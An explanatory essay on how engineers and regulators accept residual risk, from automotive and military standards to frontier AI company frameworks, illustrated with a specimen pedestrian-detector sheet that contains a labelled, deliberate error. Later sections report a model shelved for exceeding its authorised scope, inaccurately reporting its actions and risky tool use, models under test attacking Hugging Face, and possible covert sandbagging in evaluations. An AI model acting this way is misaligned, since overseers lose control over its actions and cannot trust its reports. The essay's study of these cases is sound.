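Under *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), the developer keeps reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a radar costs $100 per car and would prevent two deaths over the life of a fleet of 10,000 cars. That is $500,000 per death prevented, and the developer should fit it. A second radar at the same price that would prevent one death in a hundred such fleets costs $100 million per death prevented, and the developer could reasonably decline it. If the list of failure modes is open, the developer can't estimate the cost of removing weaknesses that nobody has found, but can still consider general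 measures, such as making the car drive more slowly near crossings.

A comparative criterion requires the new system to be no worse than the present one, usually a competent human driver. The French version is called GAMAB, for "globally at least as good". A related principle, *positive risk balance*, requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. These criteria are easy to explain to the public, but a total doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city hit 20 pedestrians a year at crossings, ten of them in dark clothing, and self-driving cars would hit 16, of whom 14 wear dark clothing. The cars would meet the criterion because they hit fewer pedestrians in total, even though they would hit four more people in dark clothing. The rationale should report both the total and the number in dark clothing.

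The third kind of criterion is a fixed numerical target. One way to choose the number is *minimal endogenous mortality*, which limits the risk from a new system to a small fraction of the natural death rate among young people. Abbaspour and colleagues use an example target of at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres.

A fixed target is the easiest to check if the engineers can connect it to what they measure. In the same paper, a sample requirement for a module that recognises suitable roads allows one wrong answer in ten hours, which at 100 kilometres an hour is one every 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, no more than one in 1,000 of these wrong answers may lead to an undesired event, and the rationale would have to show why so few do. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the requirements only as a proof of concept. They propose testing the resulting risk against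 the target and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high.

### Components that never get a rationale

An acceptance criterion has no effect on a component that nobody assesses. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives safety level A, and a total of 10 gives D, the strictest. An event with a total of 6 or less is rated *QM*, for "quality management", and needs no special safety requirements.

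Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm apply this to a feature that lets a driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. In one scenario, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, and its learned perception module places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The analysts rated the event S2, E2 and C2, which total 6, so it is QM. The analysts explain in their worksheet that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe.

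They then analysed the same event under ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, including harm from a component's performance limits. The severity and controllability ratings were both above zero, so the standard requires an assessment of the residual risk. QM is a rating for malfunctions, so a team that takes it to mean "not relevant to safety" would wrongly skip this assessment and never write a rationale.

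Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the hands-off feature's risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they do not count how many teams make the mistake. But the event in their example would lose its exemption if any one of the three ratings rose by a single step, because the total would then be 7 and the event would be level A. The controllability rating is especially doubtful because, as they point out, the driver may not know the conditions in which the feature is safe.

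Assessing every learned component would produce more paperwork, and Hinsdale warned that a long critical-item list can hide its most important entries. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt some components and give a short written reason for each exemption. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard required such a reason for any item that analysts left out of a study.

### A specimen sheet for the pedestrian detector

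The screening would not exempt the pedestrian detector, because the car drives itself and nobody is ready to take control. The sheet below shows what an acceptance rationale for the detector's most serious failure mode might contain. All the numbers, versions and dates are invented, and the sheet contains a deliberate mistake.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Pedestrian detector, version 4.2, with tracker version 2.0 |
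| Function | Box every person the car could hit on or near the crossing, from 50 metres away |
| Operating domain | UK roads in daylight, up to 60 km/h |
| Failure mode | Missed: no box around a pedestrian |
| Known conditions | Dark clothes against a dark background; people partly hidden by parked vehicles; distant people in dull light |
| Effect and severity | The tracker drops the pedestrian and the car may not brake; Category I |
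| Why it remains | Two rounds of new images cut the miss rate from 2.0% to 1.2%; a third round, a larger network and longer training made no measurable difference |
| Evidence | A separate team filmed 2,000 approaches to occupied crossings; the detector missed the pedestrian in 1,080 of 90,000 images, or 1.2% |
| Controls | The tracker keeps a pedestrian through two missed frames; a radar guard brakes for solid objects in the car's path |
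| Search for unlisted failures | Guide words, a software search for clusters of errors, and a review of 60 failures from road trials; 3 of the 60 were the only one of their kind, so about 5% of future failures may be of a new kind |
| What is unknown | Performance in snow; performance for wheelchair users, who appear in only 12 approaches; the reason for about a fifth of the misses |
| Acceptance criterion | The tracker loses a pedestrian on at most 1 approach in 10,000 |
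| Claimed residual risk | The tracker loses a pedestrian only after three misses in a row: 0.012 × 0.012 × 0.012 = 1.7 in a million |
| Decision | Accept |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, or sooner if anyone changes the detector, tracker, camera or operating domain, or if a car in service loses a pedestrian in a condition not listed here |
| Approval | A named person outside the detector team |

The sheet has three entries that a Shuttle sheet did not need: the search for unlisted failures, what is unknown, and the expiry. The entry on unknowns is probably the most useful to a signer. The team can learn almost nothing about the miss rate for wheelchair users from twelve approaches with a wheelchair user, so the signer could insist on more data or exclude some crossings until the team has it.

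### Why three misses in a row are not one in a million

The claimed residual risk of 1.7 in a million can't be compared directly with the criterion of one in 10,000, although it is nearly 60 times lower, because it is the chance of misses in three particular frames and the criterion applies to a whole approach. An approach has 45 frames in the second and a half before the car must begin to brake, so a run of three misses could start at any of the first 43. Even if the misses were independent, the chance of at least one such run would be about one in 14,000, which only just meets the criterion.

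They are not independent, because whatever hid a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next.

The overall miss rate does not show how strongly the misses cluster. All four detectors in the next table miss 1.2 percent of frames.

| How the misses occur | Chance that three given frames in a row are all misses |
|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 1.7 in a million |
| Only among the 4% of pedestrians in dark coats, each missed in 30% of frames, independently | 1,080 in a million |
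| In runs: after a miss, the next frame is also a miss 80% of the time | 7,680 in a million |
| 1.2% of pedestrians are missed in every frame, and the rest in none | 12,000 in a million |

The answer in the second row is over 600 times higher than in the first, even though the frames are independent for any one pedestrian, because the coat makes all of its wearer's frames hard. A team that calculates with an average over all pedestrians implicitly assumes that each frame shows a different person.

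The third row is a plausible pattern for a real detector. The average run of misses would last five frames, so the 1,080 misses on the sheet would form about 216 runs. About 64 percent of these would last at least three frames. The tracker would therefore lose a pedestrian on roughly 140 of the 2,000 approaches, or 7 percent, and the detector would fail the criterion by a factor of about 700. Losing a pedestrian may not lead to an accident, because the detector may find her again or the radar may stop the car, but the sheet's reason for accepting the risk no longer holds.

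Giving the tracker a longer memory would not be enough. To meet the criterion, it would have to keep a pedestrian through about a second of missing boxes, which is most of the time available before braking. It also can't track someone the detector has never found. Slowing to 30 kilometres an hour before the crossing would help more, because it would leave over five seconds before the car has to brake. The team could then change the criterion to whether the tracker is following the pedestrian when the car has to brake, and count the approaches that fail. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, the team would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

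The same mistake can occur with duplicate equipment. Paul and colleagues give their runway system three cameras, each with its own neural network. The flight management system, which combines their outputs, must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. If each network were dangerously wrong once in 1,000 landings, independently of the others, all three would be wrong together once in a billion landings.

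However, the rule detects only disagreement, so three networks that make the same mistake would set off no alarm. Paul and colleagues studied a single model, trained on simulated images from a camera on the right wing at one airport. Its error on night images is four to six times its error in the other conditions. If all three units used this model or the same training images, they could all be wrong at night in the same way. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple illustration and claim no failure rate for it, but a team that reused the design would need evidence about how often the units fail together.

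### Arguments that confirm what their authors want

The mistake on the specimen sheet is convenient for the people who wrote the sheet, and reflects a wider problem. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, which is *confirmation bias*. She would rather they looked for ways it is unsafe.

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

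The usual reply is to have someone independent review the case, which helps only if the reviewers have the time, the expertise and the raw data to disagree. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, who did not catch the problem. Paul and colleagues apply a similar idea to the data. They want the people who verify the finished network to use different data from its developers, and neither group to see the other's, so that the test is not biased towards a pass.

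Another reply, from Bloomfield and colleagues, is to write the doubts into the case itself. They call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. A defeater may contradict the claim, as when a test car loses a pedestrian whom the detector should have found, or only weaken the support for it, as when the test images include no wheelchair users. Examples in their templates include the possibility that the case is incomplete or affected by personal bias. They also suggest writing a *counter-case*, an argument that the claim is false. They held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters.

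After the doubts are written down, someone has to decide whether the answers are good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from a set of doubts as a research topic, and expect that engineers will often simply judge that a doubt is no longer significant. If the people who wrote the case make that judgement, their bias can return, so it is better for the person who raised a doubt to decide when the team has answered it.

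Someone writing a counter-case to the specimen sheet would try to show that the tracker often loses pedestrians. Checking the sheet's arithmetic would not help, because it is correct. But the recordings of the 2,000 approaches would contain about 140 in which the detector missed someone three times in a row, and finding one would be enough to question whether multiplying was justified.

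## Who signs, and when the acceptance lapses

The specimen sheet for the pedestrian detector has an approver from outside the detector team and an expiry date. Whether those entries protect anyone depends on four questions about the arrangements behind them:

- *Who has authority?* The signer must be able to refuse, and a refusal must stop the release.
- *Whom must the signer consult?* Usually these are the people who will use the system or live with its risks.
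- *Who is independent?* At least one reviewer should lose nothing if the release is late.
- *What ends the approval?* It could be a date, a change to the system or new evidence about the risk.

### Rank and risk in the US military

In the US military, the size of the risk determines who signs. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a standard for system safety, analysts rate each hazard by the severity of the accident it could cause and by how likely that accident is over the life of one vehicle or other item. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

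| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

*DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, specifies who can accept a risk at each level. The program manager can accept low and medium risks. A program executive officer can accept serious risks, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a service such as the Army.

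For serious and high risks, a *user representative* must also formally agree. This person speaks for the units that will use the system and has the same rank as the signer, so the signer can't simply overrule them. The project needs the signature before it exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, whether in tests or in service. During a test, the user representative comes from the command responsible for whatever is at risk.

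Suppose the Army buys a self-driving truck with the pedestrian detector, and analysts expect one fatal accident in ten million approaches to a crossing. The ratings refer to the life of the truck, so if it makes 20,000 approaches, the chance of a fatal accident is one in 500. The risk is then at least serious, and a more senior official must decide whether to accept it, with the users' agreement. A program manager who is behind schedule has a reason to measure the risk per approach instead, because the accident would then be rated improbable and the risk medium, which the manager can accept alone.

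No fixed limit applies to how much risk the signer may accept. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation.

The Department assesses software differently because it considers that nobody can estimate a software function's failure probability from historical data. Analysts combine severity with the amount of control the software has to determine how thoroughly they must examine it. The Department counts data as part of software, so this includes the detector's weights. If an error could kill someone, the strictest level applies even when a separate safety device would have time to intervene. At that level, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth.

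If the team leaves any of this work unfinished, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The program manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the high risk. This is a good rule for a learned component because it sends the decision to a more senior person when the engineers know less. But it is also easy to get around, since a reviewer could read the detector's short program, mark the code analysis as complete and learn almost nothing about which pedestrians the detector will miss.

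The standard was not written for such components. According to a 2023 talk published by the NDIA, a US defence industry association, it contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. In 2024 a working group was still considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government, according to another NDIA talk.

A military risk acceptance holds for a given system configuration, set of operating parameters and environment, according to a 2012 NDIA briefing on the policy. It has no fixed expiry date. If accident reports or user feedback reveal a new hazard, or show that a known risk is higher or lower than the signer believed, someone with the right authority must accept the revised risk. For as long as the system exists, the project must also keep a record of the configuration the signer approved.

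### Approving a version that doesn't exist yet

A truck's brake configuration may stay the same for years, but a company might retrain a detector every month, and better average results can hide a new weakness. Suppose version 4.3 of the detector misses 1.0 percent of pedestrians, down from 1.2 percent for version 4.2. Its miss rate for wheelchair users has risen from 2 to 20 percent, a risk that the person who signed for version 4.2 never accepted. The average hardly reflects this increase because only one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair.

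Requiring a full new approval for every version would be safer in one respect, but it would also delay improvements and discourage engineers from fixing known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. It has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
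2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. Under such a plan, the manufacturer might retrain a model that marks tumours on images from a new scanner. Using the model for a different disease would need a new application.

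The FDA therefore approves a procedure, and the manufacturer judges whether each version has passed. The protection this gives depends on the test. Suppose a new version must find at least 90 percent of the tumours in a set of 200. A version with a true detection rate of 88 percent has about a 23 percent chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains five such versions and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 72 percent. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts or require a larger test, and would set separate limits for groups of patients whose results the average could hide.

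Under the EU AI Act, a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit and does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider makes it, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the provider also assesses its own compliance. A named person must sign a declaration of conformity, which states that the system complies with the Act, but that person does not have to accept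 any particular risk by name.

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 9 would not apply directly to the pedestrian detector.

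### How AI companies decide

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models mostly write their own approval rules. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then advises whether they are sufficient. Company leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

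This makes it fairly clear who has authority and who is consulted. It does less to ensure independence, because the advisers work for the company that wants to release the model. The users and bystanders who would bear the risk have no one like the military's user representative to speak for them.

TechCrunch (2025) reported that OpenAI drew criticism in December 2024 for a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version of a model than the one it deployed. An engineer would regard this as a configuration error because, even if the results were accurate, they described a version that was not deployed.

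OpenAI has since made its rules on updates more explicit. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new tools increases the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this risk process to models the company has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

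The limited coverage of internal use matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from models under test. Under the military rule, somebody would have had to accept the risk of that test beforehand. It would also have been unclear whom to consult, since Hugging Face, which suffered the damage, had no part in the test and nobody to represent it.

By August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs for the most capable models could continue. This would bring the decision to accept the risk forward to training, when the model has no customers but can already do damage.

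Such a safety case would be unusual, because safety cases normally concern deployment in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). For a training run, the context would be the company's own computers and everything the model could reach from them. The model would also keep changing after the signature, so the safety case would need something like the FDA's change plan, with limits on what the model may become and conditions for stopping the run.

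Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around published Risk Reports and safety roadmaps. A Risk Report is closer to a safety case than to a critical-item sheet. The new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reader may learn more about the risk from the new reports than from the old policy, but an unfavourable report no longer automatically leads to a refusal.

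OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar provision. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The risk each company will accept therefore depends partly on what its competitors do. One argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the market to a careless one, but the danger to a bystander is the same whichever company is ahead.

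### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI refused acceptance in the engineering sense. It tested a finished candidate, found weaknesses and decided not to expose users to them.

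OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model sometimes tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. It had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up on a hard task.

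The table sets these public statements against the entries that an acceptance document would need.

| Entry | What became public |
|---|---|
| Failure modes | Exceeding its authorised scope; misreporting its actions |
| Evidence | Worse results than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the press reports did not name |
| Acceptance criterion | A "bar", without a figure |
| Benefit on the other side | Less tendency to give up on hard tasks |
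| Who decided | The company; Jain explained the decision |
| What would reverse it | Not stated |

The two evaluations come from Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The public learned the reasons from remarks to reporters, without scores or a written decision. These remarks are more informative than a bare announcement because they identify the unacceptable behaviour, but they don't show how often the model exceeded its scope or how close it came to passing.

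OpenAI had given much fuller reasons for releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra that month. In its published safety overview, OpenAI argued that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and described protections against misuse. A company naturally writes more about a product it is selling, but the reasons for a refusal are also useful, because the next signer can learn from them what an improved version has to achieve.

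The refusal also applied to one kind of exposure, release to users. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe inside the company too, but that the bar is "extremely high" for models that it ships to users. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that the bar should be lower for internal use.

### Outside auditors

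Company policies used to be vague about outside checks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that all three policies in one comparison stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, applies most strictly to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law and assesses its internal controls. The law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according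 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The law also requires a developer to publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Retraining that leaves the average scores unchanged might not count as a substantial modification, even if it makes the model behave much worse on one kind of task.

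Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from disclosure to verification. However, the auditor verifies compliance and does not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a developer's published safety framework allowed a release with a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed the framework without objecting to that number. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

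Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins (2026) list maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is 0.6 percent of the annual revenue at which the audit duty begins, so a developer may worry more about the published findings than about the fine.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. The executives who signed it promised to follow procedures, but none of them thereby accepted the risk of a particular model. Earlier that month, in *The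 AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements, which would give such promises legal force.

### What a name is worth

Supporters of named signers argue that when responsibility is spread across a company, nobody is responsible. They say a person who has to sign will ask more questions beforehand, and investigators will know whom to question afterwards. Critics answer that a signer who is under schedule pressure and can't inspect the model contributes only a name.

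The Challenger waiver supports both sides, since investigators could identify the people who approved it but their signatures did not stop the flights. The military scheme deals with schedule pressure by sending serious risks above the program manager and requiring the users' agreement. It helps less with inspection, because a senior official is further from the technical work and depends on a summary, usually prepared by the project that wants the approval.

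OpenAI's refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim. The company announced the refusal a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. The decision also shows that people can refuse a model without understanding its weights, if they see it exceed its scope in tests. The commercial cost was probably moderate, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and OpenAI said that other models would follow soon. This is only one case, and the public does not know who made the final decision.

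A passed test is weaker grounds for approving a release than a failed test is for refusing one, particularly if the model might behave differently outside the test. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra covertly held back in tests, the company would probably be unable to catch it. The person who approved the release could therefore have read every result carefully and still not known whether to believe them.

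Commercial pressure can also shape the rules before anyone signs. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it no longer required testing for persuasion risks before a release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. Another researcher, not affiliated with OpenAI, thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of use, partly because it is hard to evaluate before release. Even a conscientious signer following the new rules would no longer have had to consider the risk.

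A signature is therefore worth more when the signer must apply a criterion that someone else set in advance. If OpenAI retrains GPT-6.1 Astra and releases it next year, outsiders will want to know whether the model improved or the criterion was relaxed. From 2028, an auditor with access to the company's records might be able to find out, but only if someone wrote down what the criterion was in September 2026.
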